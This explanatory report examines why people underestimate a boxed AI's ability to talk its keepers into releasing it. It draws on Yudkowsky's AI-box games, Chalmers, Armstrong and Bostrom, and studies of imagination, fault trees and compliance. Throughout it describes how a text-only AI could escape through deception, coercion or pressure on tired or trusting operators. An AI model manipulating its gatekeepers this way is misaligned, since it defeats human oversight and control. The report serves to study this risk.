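# Why people underestimate manipulation through conversation compared with physical workarounds

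## The two claims, and the text-only AI they are about

AI boxing is a proposed safeguard against dangerous artificial intelligence. Developers run the system on sealed hardware, give it no machinery or network connection, and leave it a single channel for exchanging written messages with the people in charge. The usual objection is that a sufficiently capable system would use that channel to persuade them to let it out.

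Eliezer Yudkowsky presented the disagreement as a short dialogue in *AI-Box Experiments*, a message he posted to a mailing list on 6 July 2002. A proposer asks why developers don't keep an AI in sealed hardware, with one communication line to its programmers, until they feel sure that it is safe. An objector grants that this might work for an AI less intelligent than people, but says that a "transhuman" AI, meaning one more intelligent than any human, would convince its keepers to release it, however strong the box, because "Humans are not secure." The proposer cannot see how talk alone could make someone act against their own wishes, and the objector replies that the AI would change those wishes. The proposer answers, "I can always just say no", and cannot think of anything even a transhuman could say to change that. The objector then offers to settle the matter with a role-played game and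 a ten-dollar stake.

Yudkowsky introduced the dialogue by asking readers whether it sounded familiar, so he was presenting a type of conversation rather than a record of a particular one. The dialogue already contains most of the terms needed to discuss the subject, though it uses them loosely.

### Two routes past a barrier

A text-only AI is an AI that can affect the world only through text that people read. It may write at any length and for months, but nothing outside the machine changes until a reader acts. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, uses the name Oracle AI for nearly the same thing, a confined system with no physical manipulators, which people can reach only through text messages. He adds that the arrangement "feels superficially safer" than it is.

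An operator is a person who runs, questions or supervises an AI and can act on what it says. A gatekeeper is an operator whose task is to refuse the AI wider access.

This report compares two ways of getting past a barrier. A physical workaround defeats the barrier itself, as when a burglar forces the lock on a warehouse door. The term also covers software, such as a program that exploits a bug to get out of the restricted part of a computer. The conversational route leaves the barrier intact and influences a person who has permission to open it. For example, a man in overalls tells the warehouse guard that he has come about the boiler, and the guard lets him in.

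A person can release an AI without understanding that they are doing so. Yudkowsky's rules for his role-played games count a win for the AI only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases it. He concedes that a real AI could escape with much less, for example, if a gatekeeper accepted the blueprint for a manufacturing device or allowed a supposedly one-way internet connection. He also excludes people who have the means to free the AI but no right to do so, such as "a night janitor with a cellphone". These exclusions make sense in a game meant to test a strong claim, but a laboratory assessing its actual exposure would have to include all of these cases.

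People often use several words interchangeably for what the visitor does to the guard. Persuasion, the broadest, means changing what someone believes or does through communication, fairly or unfairly. If the boiler really is about to burst and the visitor persuades the guard by saying so, he wrongs nobody. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, bypassing their judgment or exploiting its weaknesses. Its plainest form is deception, which means deliberately creating a false belief, as when the visitor invents the boiler. But the visitor can also manipulate without lying, by turning up at the end of a double shift and talking so fast that the tired guard never checks the list of expected callers. Coercion works by threat. A visitor who threatens to tell the guard's employer about an old conviction leaves the guard's judgment intact but makes the consequences of refusing worse.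 Social engineering is what security professionals call getting access by deceiving or pressing people instead of defeating equipment. It covers the invented boiler, the rushed guard and the blackmail, but not the honest warning.

A text-only AI could in principle attempt any of these, but some are harder than others. It can lie in a single sentence, but to make a credible threat it needs a way to carry it out. Because it can only write, it would have to rely on what it knows, such as a secret it could reveal to the next reader, or on people willing to act for it.

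### What is in dispute

The proposer and the objector are having two arguments at once, one about how people judge and one about what a machine could do.

The claim about judgment is that people underestimate how likely an AI is to manipulate someone through conversation, compared with physical workarounds. The claim about capability is that a text-only AI could manipulate its operators. Yudkowsky kept the two apart in his rules. He tied the restrictions on the AI player to the statement that a transhuman can "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal", and the restrictions on the gatekeeper to the statement of someone who "can't imagine" being persuaded once their mind is made up. The two claims are easy to confuse. A sceptic who can't think of any persuasive words wrongly concludes that there are none, and a believer who notices that the sceptic is overconfident wrongly concludes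 that the AI would win.

Whether a text-only AI is dangerous and whether people underestimate it are separate questions, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the AI would get past a gatekeeper once in ten thousand attempts, but people put the figure at one in ten million while judging physical break-outs accurately. They would be wrong about conversation by a factor of a thousand, yet the AI would still be close to harmless. Now suppose it would succeed half the time, and people expect exactly that because they grew up with films about persuasive computers. The danger would be grave, but there would be no misjudgment to explain.

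The claim about judgment is comparative. It is true if the probability people assign to an escape, divided by the actual probability, is lower for conversation than for physical workarounds. If each route has a 2 percent chance of success and people assign 1 percent to each, they underestimate both equally, and the claim is false. If conversation has a 1 percent chance and people assign 2 percent, while physical escape has a 0.1 percent chance and people assign 1 percent, they overestimate both, but the claim is true because they overestimate conversation twofold and physical escape tenfold. Evidence that people are too confident of their own resistance is therefore not enough to support the claim, which also requires evidence of how they judge physical workarounds.

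To test this claim, researchers have to compare people's estimates with what happens. In the simplest design, they describe a request to one group and ask what share of people would comply (predicted compliance), then make the request to another group and count how many do (actual compliance). They need a similar comparison for equipment, between how often people think attackers defeat the barrier and how often attackers actually do.

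The proposer of 2002 speaks only for himself, but whoever designs a laboratory's security needs to predict how other people will behave. The third-person effect is the tendency to think that messages influence other people more than oneself. Someone with that tendency might be overconfident about their own firmness but right, or even too pessimistic, about everyone else's.

The claim about capability requires a different kind of evidence, measured influence on people who can act. Experiments on attitudes bear on the claim, but they measure whether a chat moves someone a few points on a scale of agreement, and that change may be brief. A gatekeeper has to act against instructions, with consequences that may be serious, so it takes a good deal of argument to get from those experiments to the claim. A comparison group is also necessary, because some gatekeepers would open the door without any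 encouragement.

On the other hand, the word "could" makes the claim modest, because an AI with many readers needs to persuade only one of them. If each of n operators has an independent probability p of giving way, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a thousand operators and p at one in a thousand, that is about 63 percent. Real operators are not independent, since they share training and warn one another, so the figure illustrates how the probability rises with the number of operators but is not a forecast. The proposer may be right that he would always refuse, but that is little evidence that every other operator would.

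### The idea from 2002 to 2014

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the objection before Yudkowsky did. He argued in 1993 that a mind confined to a house and thinking a million times faster than its masters would eventually come up with helpful advice that happened to set it free. Yudkowsky added the sceptic who cannot imagine what the AI could say to win its release, and asked how much that failure of imagination counts as evidence. He also added the games, whose results he calls "strictly anecdotal evidence".

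The philosopher David Chalmers gave the objection a more general form in 2010. He considers an AI confined to a simulated world from which nothing can leak. To be useful, the AI would have to affect people in some way, and somebody would at least have to observe it, which would let information out. Its creators would presumably also keep some means of giving it more access, since many of the benefits they hope for depend on it. A person would therefore control a deliberate way out. An AI in communication with that person could describe what it would do outside, such as cure diseases, end poverty, and save people who will otherwise die in the coming months. Some of this might be true, which is part of the difficulty. Chalmers also argues that the AI might not need conversation at all. A system far more intelligent than its observers, with access to human writings, could model their psychology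 and behave inside its simulated world in whatever way would lead them to let it out.

Chalmers thinks confinement is almost certainly impossible for systems far beyond human intelligence, though still worth having in the early stages. The argument gives strong reasons to believe that a channel exists and that the keepers have motives to widen it. It gives weaker reasons to believe that any message would work on a determined keeper, because it assumes that a great enough intelligence would find one.

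Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed question-answering AI in a 2012 paper. In his companion paper, Armstrong calls social engineering the confined AI's most dangerous tool and its fastest way of getting power. He describes physical precautions as the part of the problem that engineers understand well, and says a well-designed physical box would prevent every escape except one by social engineering. If he is right, social engineering makes up a larger share of the remaining risk each time the box improves, and a developer who judges safety by the box will overestimate it by more.

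Armstrong also has an answer for the proposer who can't imagine how the AI would get out. He asks his readers to put themselves in the AI's place, with its intellectual resources, and says that most people can then think of three or four plausible ways out. He cites no survey, so this is a conjecture, but it suggests that what people can imagine depends on whether they picture themselves as the guard or the prisoner. Someone in the guard's place looks for a sentence that would move him and finds none, while someone in the prisoner's place starts from the guards' rivalries, hopes and scruples, which give him plenty to use.

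Bostrom brought the argument to a much wider public in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the book's sixth chapter, he lists six abilities that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world. Hacking and social manipulation are the two that would help it escape human control, and heаpresents neither as the exotic one. A summary of the ninth chapter, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), describes the people who type in the questions as gatekeepers between the AI and the world, and says a clever AI could trick them. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* quotes Bostrom's line "Human beings are not secure systems," which clearly echoes the 2002 dialogue.

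The same ninth chapter also gives an example of a physical escape that people may overlook. A sealed computer might send radio signals by shuffling electrons around inside its own processors. The IEET summary asks how many readers had thought of that before someone pointed it out, and presumably few had. People can fail to imagine physical escapes as well as conversational ones, and we would need to measure whether they miss the conversational ones more often.

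None of these authors measured the capability, and their agreement is weak evidence about it because they were passing along and refining one line of thought. Chalmers and Armstrong both cite Yudkowsky's games, and Bostrom co-wrote the 2012 paper. The rest is reasoning about machines that did not exist at the time.

### How well the text-only case fits 2026

The machine in the dialogue had one terminal and one decision to influence. Many AIs in 2026 can also run code, browse the web, send messages and alter files, and such a system can sometimes get past a software restriction without a human accomplice. The text-only case is out of date as a description of these systems, but it is still useful for isolating the influence an AI has without tools, which must pass through a reader.

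Many people read what an AI writes and act on it. A programmer reads an AI's explanation of a code change before accepting it. A supervisor reads an AI's reason for requesting access to a database and approves the request. Someone at home asks about a quarrel with a sister and follows the advice. The programmer and the supervisor are gatekeepers, though probably neither would use the word. In one respect they are easier to get past than the gatekeeper of 2002, because he knew that the text in front of him was an attempt to get out, while they see requests like this all day and nearly all of them are harmless. The person at home is not a gatekeeper, and is included only because the same means of influence work on anyone who reads.

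In another respect, the operators of 2026 are better placed than Yudkowsky's gatekeepers, because they can check a log of what the AI has done, ask a colleague, or close the window and come back the next day. Yudkowsky required his gatekeepers to stay in the conversation for the agreed time and not to discuss it with anyone.

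## Why what is easy to picture seems more likely

The proposer in the 2002 dialogue tried to picture a conversation that would end with him opening the box. He couldn't, and he took that as a reason to think the box was safe. People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it happening.

### Running an event through in the mind

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, by which people judge something to be common or likely if examples come to mind easily. People can remember some examples, such as cars breaking down, but have to imagine others. Someone who wondered in 1981 whether American troops would seize the Saudi oilfields within ten years had nothing to remember and had to work out how it might happen. *The Simulation Heuristic* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1981) describes how people judge the likelihood of such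 events by how easily they can imagine them happening. Most people who think about a confined AI have no escapes to remember, so they also have to imagine one.

The person starts from the situation as they understand it, often with an outcome in mind, and tries to imagine how the situation could lead to that outcome. Kahneman and Tversky compare this to running a statistical model many times to see how often each outcome occurs. Without counting, the person senses how easily the outcome came about in their imagination and treats that ease as a measure of how strongly the real situation tends toward it.

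People find some changes to past events easier to imagine than others. Researchers told students about two travellers who shared a limousine, got stuck in traffic and reached the airport thirty minutes after their flights were due to leave. Mr. Crane learned that his flight had left on time, and Mr. Tees that his had left only five minutes earlier. Ninety-six percent of the students said Mr. Tees was more upset. Both men had expected to miss their flights, and both did, but it is easier to imagine saving five minutes than thirty.

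In a longer experiment, students read about a banker, Mr. Jones, who dies when a drugged boy drives a truck into his car at a crossing. Some read that Jones had taken an unusual route home that day, and others that he had left work unusually early. They then completed a sentence beginning "If only", as his family might have. When the route was unusual, 33 students changed the route and 2 changed the time he left. When he had left early, 8 changed the route and 16 changed the time. Students mostly imagined the accident being avoided by returning something unusual to normal, and seldom by adding something unusual. Nobody wrote that Jones would have lived if he had reached the crossing two or three seconds sooner.

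If the same preference governs forecasts, it makes escape through conversation seem less likely. Someone imagining the escape starts with a keeper who has resolved to refuse, and the AI gets out only if the keeper acts out of character. Kahneman and Tversky suggest, from what they call informal observations, that a story's plausibility depends much more on its weakest link than on how many links it has. A story about persuasion would then seem about as plausible as the moment when the keeper gives way.

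The students' choices also depended on whose point of view they took. In a version that told them more about the boy, 68 percent of those who completed the sentence for his relatives removed him from the scene, usually by keeping the car keys out of his reach. Only 28 percent of those who completed it for Jones's relatives mentioned the boy. This somewhat supports Armstrong's conjecture that people think of more ways out when they put themselves in the AI's place. The support is indirect because the students were undoing a past event, and the researchers called the work preliminary.

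Kahneman and Tversky also suggested, but had not tested, that people underestimate outcomes produced by slow, small changes and outcomes that can happen in many ways, each of them unlikely. An operator gradually coming to trust an AI over months of conversation would be a slow change. Persuasion may also succeed in many unlikely ways, because an AI that fails with one approach can try another. But an attacker looking for a software flaw can also try many unlikely approaches, so this second bias gives no clear reason to expect people to underestimate persuasion more than software attacks.

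### Trying to imagine something and failing

Imagining an event can make people expect it more. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment conducted before the 1976 American presidential election. Students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, and they tended to predict a win for the candidate they had imagined as the winner. Earlier researchers had thought that people who explain a hypothetical event come to expect it because they invent causes for it. Carroll argued that the event might seem more likely just because it had become easier to imagine.

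The effect can extend to behaviour. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) describes earlier work in which homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television later subscribed more often than other homeowners.

All of these events were easy to imagine. Sherman and colleagues tested what happens when people try to imagine something and find it hard. They told some participants about a disease with symptoms that are easy to picture, such as a headache, and others about one with symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Some participants imagined having the symptoms and others only read about them. Imagining the easy symptoms made people think they were more likely to catch the disease, while imagining the hard ones made them think it less likely.

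People who imagined a set of symptoms gave different answers from people who had only read the same description. This difference can't be explained by how common the symptoms are, because both groups were given the same ones. If easily pictured symptoms are also more common, people may sensibly have expected the more common illness, but that would only explain a difference between the two sets of symptoms.

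The experiment suggests that the proposer's attempt may have done harm. If persuasion is like the disease whose symptoms were hard to imagine, someone who tries to imagine giving way and fails may end up more confident of resisting than someone who never tried. But an illness differs greatly from a conversation, and the participants had no reason to be proud of their resistance to the disease. Pride might make the effect larger, or it might make people so confident beforehand that failing to imagine giving way would change little.

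### What people forget when a diagram leaves it out

Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to work out how a system might fail. The failure is at the top, and its possible causes branch out below. If the tree leaves out an important cause and nobody notices, a safety assessment based on it will be too optimistic.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when causes are missing. They asked students to imagine 100 occasions when a car fails to start and delays the driver by at least a minute, and to divide them among the causes on a diagram. One group saw six named causes and a seventh category, "all other problems". Two other groups saw diagrams with three of the named causes removed. Their instructions warned them that the named causes probably didn't cover every possibility. The same researchers later published the average answers in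 *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), shown here as percentages.

| Cause | Full diagram (93 students) | Starting, ignition and mischief removed (29) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed |
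| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| What "all other" should have been | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

The bottom row is the sum of the shares that the full-diagram group gave to the removed causes and to "all other problems". Without the starting system, ignition and mischief, the share for "all other problems" should have risen by 39 percentage points. It rose by 6, about 16 percent of that amount, and the rest went to the causes still on the page. With the battery, fuel and engine removed, it rose by about 28 percent of the amount it should have.

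Professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years in the trade, did better, but still not well. Slovic and colleagues report that 13 mechanics who saw the full diagram attributed 6 percent of starting failures to "all other problems". Another 16, who saw the diagram without the starting system, ignition and mischief, attributed 21.5 percent to that category, when they should have attributed 44.1 percent. The increase of 15.5 points was about 41 percent of what it should have been. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

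These comparisons use the judgment of the people who saw the full diagram as the standard, and nobody checked that judgment against records from garages. The full-diagram group may have overestimated how often the ignition is at fault. The experiment still shows that people's answers depend heavily on which causes they are shown, and the two groups' differing answers cannot both be right.

One possible explanation is that people trust whoever drew the diagram and reasonably assume that any cause missing from it is minor. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this by varying the credibility of the story behind the diagram. They also examined whether people fail to think of the missing causes and whether they are unsure which category a cause belongs to. They concluded that failing to think of causes is a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and that unclear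 categories can make it worse.

Suppose an assessor is estimating how a confined AI might escape. In this invented example, a complete list would lead her to attribute 35 of every 100 escapes to software flaws, 15 to network setup mistakes, 10 to hardware theft or tampering, 30 to a persuaded operator, and 10 to everything else. If her list omits the persuaded operator, "everything else" should rise to 40. If she moves only 16 percent of the operator's share there, as the students did, it rises to about 15. The other 25 points go to the remaining listed causes, and if she divides them proportionally, software flaws now account for about 50 escapes in 100. Even if she does as well as the mechanics, "everything else" reaches only 22. She may also decide that escape is less likely overall, and spend less on preventing it.

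The way a list groups causes can distort the estimate even when the list leaves nothing out. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people rated a cause as more important when it appeared as two branches instead of one. A security team that lists flaws in the operating system, the browser and the network card separately, but puts everything to do with people under "human factors", would probably give too much weight to software.

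The students underrated even something as familiar as batteries when batteries were missing from the diagram, but the experiment does not show whether people forget persuasion more often than physical workarounds. Slovic and colleagues list human error among the things experts overlook in technical systems. Their example is the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, who repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems because of poor training and a badly designed control room. But nobody persuaded those operators to make mistakes, and the researchers present the case as an illustration. Armstrong and Bostrom both put social manipulation near the top of their lists. The risk of leaving it out is greater for someone making a list in their head, who has to think of each item unaided.

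### Why a tunnel needs no details

People who imagine a prisoner tunnelling out picture him scraping at a wall at night and crawling out beyond the fence. They don't usually ask where he put several tons of earth. They need even less detail to imagine a software escape. "It finds a bug" is enough, even though they couldn't name the bug, because they have seen enough security updates to know that software has undiscovered flaws.

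They could imagine persuasion just as loosely, as "it finds the right thing to say", but few people seem content with that. They want to know what the thing is, probably because they can test any answer on the spot by thinking of the sentence and seeing whether it moves them. They can't check an operating system for flaws that way. *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), an essay in which Yudkowsky looks back on his role-played games, gives two guesses people made about what he said. Some supposed that he had threatened to destroy the world once he got out, and others that he had offered the gatekeeper a trillion dollars. He remarks that a gatekeeper would probably just keep saying no to either, and he is surely right. These people had filled in the missing detail with something weak, which makes the whole story less believable than leaving it vague would.

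The test also represents the real situation poorly. The person is calm, usually sitting with a friend or a book. They know the sentence is an attempt to get the AI out because they wrote it for that purpose. They hear it once, from nobody in particular, with no history behind it. An operator might instead get a request at the end of a long shift, in the third month of working with a system that has been right about everything so far, and the request might not mention release. Even when people understand the situation, they are bad at predicting whether they would refuse, which also makes the test less reliable.

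This account of how people imagine the two routes is an inference from the experiments on simulation and imagery. It would be wrong about people who ask for details of a tunnel, as a mining engineer might well do about the earth. A software engineer who has spent years securing one system may also find "it finds a bug" as unconvincing as other people find "it finds the right words".

### "I cannot think of anything that would persuade me"

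The proposer searches for a message that would persuade him, finds none, and concludes that none exists. This follows if he would have found any such message that existed, but that unstated assumption is usually false. In Yudkowsky's essay, the person who can think of no convincing argument is merely "running a search that hasn't yet turned up a path".

How much a failed search should count depends on how likely it was to find a persuasive message if one existed. Let p be the probability, before the search, that such a message exists, and q the probability that the person would think of it if it exists. After a failed search, the probability that one exists is p(1 − q)/(1 − pq). The proposer reasons as though q were close to one. Someone who starts at 50 percent should drop to about 9 percent after a failed search if q is 90 percent, but only to about 49 percent if q is 5 percent.

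There are two reasons to think that it is small. Someone who searches for a few minutes, hoping to find nothing, will not consider many possibilities. Yudkowsky complains that people who try for five minutes often do it only so they can say they tried. Some persuasive messages also depend on facts that the listener doesn't have. For example, an operator who doesn't know that his supervisor approved the same request last week cannot compose the message that tells him so.

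Lies are a harder case, because no amount of searching would help. The warehouse guard who opened the door to a man in overalls believed something was wrong with the boiler. If he had invented the story himself to test his own firmness, he would have known the boiler was fine and felt no inclination to open the door. A person who tries a lie on himself already knows what it has to hide, so he will reject every lie, including those that would have worked on him.

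Still, introspection is sometimes good evidence. A man who has not drunk alcohol for thirty years may say that no advertisement could make him drink. He has seen thousands of advertisements in that time without drinking, so q is fairly high for him. Hardly anyone has a comparable record of resisting a patient, highly capable system with a reason to manipulate them.

Yudkowsky's essay describes a case where the inference failed. The gatekeeper in his second game said that he couldn't imagine anything even a transhuman AI could say to get him to release it, staked 20 dollars on it, and then let Yudkowsky out. Yudkowsky has never revealed what they said, so nobody else can judge why the gatekeeper let him out. Some readers on an internet forum knew the result and still couldn't imagine what would have worked. One suggested that the games were faked or that Yudkowsky had "creepy mind-control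 powers".

He later played three more games for higher stakes, against people who seemed to him more curious than convinced, and lost two of them. Those losses are a reminder that a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The proposer's failure to think of a message is weak evidence that none exists, and no evidence that one does. The proposer can still believe that he would refuse, but he needs some other reason for believing it.

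### Persuaders who are easy to picture

People can easily imagine some kinds of manipulation. They know about fraudsters who empty pensioners' bank accounts over the telephone, and about cult leaders whose followers gave up their homes and families. Fiction also has persuasive machines, such as the confined robot in the film *Ex Machina* (2014), which wins the sympathy of a young programmer who helps it escape. If people judge likelihood by what they can picture, such stories should make them overestimate the risk of manipulation through conversation.

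Research on availability gives this objection weight. Slovic and colleagues say that a vivid film could seriously distort people's judgment of a risk, and they report large errors in people's estimates of causes of death. Participants estimated that botulism killed 183 Americans a year, when it killed 2, and that diabetes killed about 1,500, when it killed nearly 39,000. Their estimates had a correlation of about 0.7 with the number of deaths that newspapers reported, though the researchers caution that newspapers may follow their readers' interests as well as shape them. People may likewise overestimate the risk of a charming machine that talks its way out of a laboratory, because it is easy to picture. But the same may be true of a machine that breaks into a missile base, which many films have shown.

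Talking about a danger can make it seem more likely, just as a film can. Slovic and colleagues describe how, in the 1970s, biologists raised the remote possibility that newly created organisms might escape from laboratories working on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms). The public grew more alarmed as people discussed the danger, although it remained hypothetical, and the scientists soon regretted mentioning it. People who worry about AI have been telling one another since at least 2002 that a confined system would persuade someone to let it out. Some of them may now overestimate this risk because the idea is so familiar. Like the proposer, who underestimates it, they would be judging the risk by how easily it comes to mind.

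The objection and the claim about judgment may hold for different targets. When people picture a fraudster deceiving a pensioner, they imagine a lonely or confused victim and see the fraud succeed without composing the telephone call. So they can imagine persuasion in as little detail as they imagine a tunnel, as long as it happens to someone else, which is also what one would expect from the third-person effect. They seem to need the exact words mainly when they imagine being persuaded themselves. If so, the simulation heuristic explains well why the proposer trusts himself, but much less well why he would trust a staff of two hundred.

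None of the experiments described here, which dealt with cars, illnesses, elections and a road accident, asked people to compare a confined AI's chances of escaping by different routes. A direct test would describe the same AI to several groups and ask each how likely it was to escape through a software flaw, by tampering with the hardware, or by persuading its keeper. Half of the participants would be told that they were the keeper, and the other half that the keeper was a stranger. If the account above is right, people should rate persuasion well below the software flaw when they are the keeper, and the gap should shrink or vanish when the keeper is a stranger. If the gap is as wide for strangers, something other than the demand for exact words must be causing it. If people rate persuasion as high as the software flaw even when they are the keeper, ease of imagining does not explain any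 misjudgment.

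## Why people expect to refuse, and what they do when asked

Yudkowsky's proposer predicted that he would always say no to the AI, and Yudkowsky offered to test this by playing the AI himself. By then, psychologists had been comparing such predictions with actual behaviour for about forty years, using other requests, more people and better records.

### The AI-box games

In an AI-box game, the person playing the AI has an agreed minimum time, usually two hours, to persuade the gatekeeper to release it willingly. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. He had agreed to pay Russell 10 dollars and McFadzean 20 if they kept him in, but both let him out.

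Those first games had no agreed rules beyond the minimum time and a promise of secrecy. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set after the second game, and says he had followed the rules for the AI player from the start. The AI player may lie and may promise any reward within the story, but can't offer the person playing the gatekeeper anything real. The gatekeeper may argue, ignore arguments or drop out of character, as long as the conversation continues. If he demands a cure for cancer, he has to accept that the AI has supplied one. If he asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. Neither player may reveal anything but the outcome unless both consent.

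A gatekeeper who only wants to win could therefore type "no" every few minutes until the time runs out. But the rules don't favour him in every way, because he won't have the second thoughts during an imaginary week that he might have during a real one.

According to *Shut up and do the impossible!*, the first two gatekeepers were both confident beforehand that they would refuse. One found it hard to imagine any words that would make him break a firm resolution. The other knew that the first had given in, but said this proved nothing. Both let out Yudkowsky, who played the AI. His policy was to play only against people who wanted to confine an AI this way and couldn't imagine it persuading them to release it.

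Yudkowsky played three later games for thousands of dollars and won only the first, so he got out in three of five games overall. Five games are too few to give a precise estimate of his chance of release. If that chance was the same in every game, its exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 15 percent to about 95 percent. If the chance were below that range, three or more releases would occur less than once in forty sets of five games, and three or fewer would be just as rare if it were above. The chance was also doubtfully equal across games, because the players and the stakes both changed after the second.

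Other people have played since. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch describes a game against a housemate called Ra. Datawitch at first dismissed the proposal because "it was impossible for me to lose". They played from separate rooms with no money at stake, went well past the two hours, and Datawitch let Ra out. A reader replied that they had played gatekeeper against a friend in about 2015 and won easily. The reader would not now play against a stranger with no ethical limits, and admitted that such a game might end differently.

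### Objections to the games

If players reveal only the outcome, nobody else can tell whether the gatekeeper gave way to something that would also work on a real one. One of Datawitch's readers pointed out that a gatekeeper might have reported a release because of a bribe, or to spread the view that boxes fail. Yudkowsky says that he bribed nobody. He kept the conversations secret so that sceptics could not read them and say, "Oh, I wouldn't have been convinced by that." Datawitch adds that both players would have held back if they had expected the conversation to be published. These are decent reasons for privacy, but the evidence is still missing. The reader's compromise seems better. A trusted third party would read the log and answer a few questions, such as whether real money changed hands.

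Published accounts may also overrepresent releases, because a gatekeeper who refuses for two hours has a dull story to tell. Another of Datawitch's readers, who had won as a gatekeeper, wondered how many people never report such wins. The published accounts of releases would look the same even if a hundred other gatekeepers had refused and said nothing. The rules recommend announcing each game and its stake in advance, which would solve the problem if everyone did it, but Datawitch told only a few friends. Yudkowsky's five games are less open to this objection because he reported his defeats.

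Other critics argue that the stakes are too low. The gatekeeper knows that no dangerous machine is at the other end, and ten dollars is a small price for an interesting evening. Some may even want to lose, so that people will take the danger more seriously. As this objection predicts, Yudkowsky was released in both of his low-stakes games but in only one of his three high-stakes games. But if three wins and two defeats were put in random order, both defeats would fall among the three high-stakes games 3 times in 10, so the pattern may well be chance. One of Datawitch's readers offered to play gatekeeper, staking at least 10,000 dollars against the challenger's 1,000, and a second offered similar terms. A series of games on those terms, announced in advance, would be better evidence than all the games so far.

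The AI player is also only a person. Datawitch says this handicap makes the releases more impressive, since a real AI might know more, think faster and have months instead of hours. That is reasonable, but the real gatekeeper would also have much more reason to refuse. These two differences have opposite effects and nobody knows how large either is, so Datawitch's description of the result as "at least weak evidence" about a far more intelligent AI seems about right.

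These objections do less to weaken the games as evidence about how well people predict their own behavior. Russell, McFadzean and Datawitch said they would refuse, knowing that the stakes were low and that a human would be typing. If they were honest, their forecasts were wrong, whatever made them give in. Still, three confident people are too few to show how often such forecasts fail.

### Handing over an unlocked phone

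The psychologists Roseanna Sommers and Vanessa Bohns compared forecasts with behaviour on a larger scale. They were interested in American law, which lets police search a person without a warrant if that person freely consents. A judge who was not there has to decide how free the consent was, and the researchers suspected that judges would underestimate the pressure to agree.

In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (Sommers and Bohns, 2019), undergraduate experimenters in everyday clothes asked 103 students in a laboratory to unlock their phones and hand them over. They explained only that they needed to take the phone out of the room for a moment "to check for some things". Another 100 students sat in the same room, met the same experimenters and read a description of the request. In this second group, 28 percent said they would hand over their phones, and 14 percent said a reasonable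 person would.

When the experimenter really asked, 100 of the 103 handed over their phones. According to the experimenters' notes, 56 did so without hesitating. Another 28 first asked a question, usually about the instructions, such as whether to take the passcode off. Fewer than ten asked what the search was for.

A second experiment, with 200 students, tested whether people comply because they don't realise that they can refuse. The experimenter told roughly half of them that they had the right to refuse without losing their place in the study or their payment. Without this notice, 12 percent of forecasters said they would comply, and 90 percent of the students who got the request did. With the notice, the figures were 30 percent and 83 percent. The fall in actual compliance was small enough to be chance. Yet the students had understood the notice, since 81 percent of those who received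 it knew that they could refuse without penalty, compared with 30 percent of the others.

Sommers and Bohns raise the possibility that participants complied because nothing very bad seemed likely to happen in a university laboratory. This may explain part of the compliance, but it explains less well the gap between predicted and actual compliance, because the forecasters were sitting in the same laboratory and could have felt equally safe.

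The question about a "reasonable person" is harder to interpret, because someone might think a reasonable person would refuse and still expect most people to comply. Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, repeated the comparison with searches of bags, with a more representative sample, and with payment for accurate predictions, and the gap remained. Greco (2024), in *Citizens found to often act against self-interest in granting police consent*, reports figures from this work that avoid the ambiguity, because the researchers asked what percentage of participants would comply. Forecasters guessed 44 percent on average, but 95 percent complied. Even the people who had just faced the request, most of whom had complied, guessed only 67 percent.

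These guesses bear on why someone who trusts himself to refuse would also trust a staff of two hundred to refuse, which ease of imagining does not explain. The forecasters overestimated how likely other people were to refuse by about 50 percentage points. It is less clear whether they think they are more likely to refuse than others, because they rated themselves more likely to comply than a reasonable person in the first phone experiment and less likely in the second.

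Sommers and Bohns also looked at behaviour outside the laboratory. Los Angeles police records show that officers asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search their cars during six months of 2006, and all but three agreed. The researchers offered 99 people online a dollar for correctly guessing the percentage who agreed. The average guess was 65 percent and the median was 80 percent. However, the police figure is suspiciously high, and studies of other places found consent rates between 85 and 90 percent. Compared with those rates, the median guess was only a little low, so the driver data are much weaker evidence of misjudgment than the student data.

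None of these people had instructions to refuse. A gatekeeper does, and so did the nurses in an earlier study.

### Nurses, shocks and office keys

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published a test of how nurses would respond to a dangerous order. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him. He asked each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, whose label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. The drug was fake and harmless, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before it reached the patient.

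Hospital rules did not allow nurses to take medication orders by telephone, and Astroten was not on the ward's list of approved drugs. Even so, 21 of the 22 nurses went to give the dose. The researchers had also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 of them said they would refuse.

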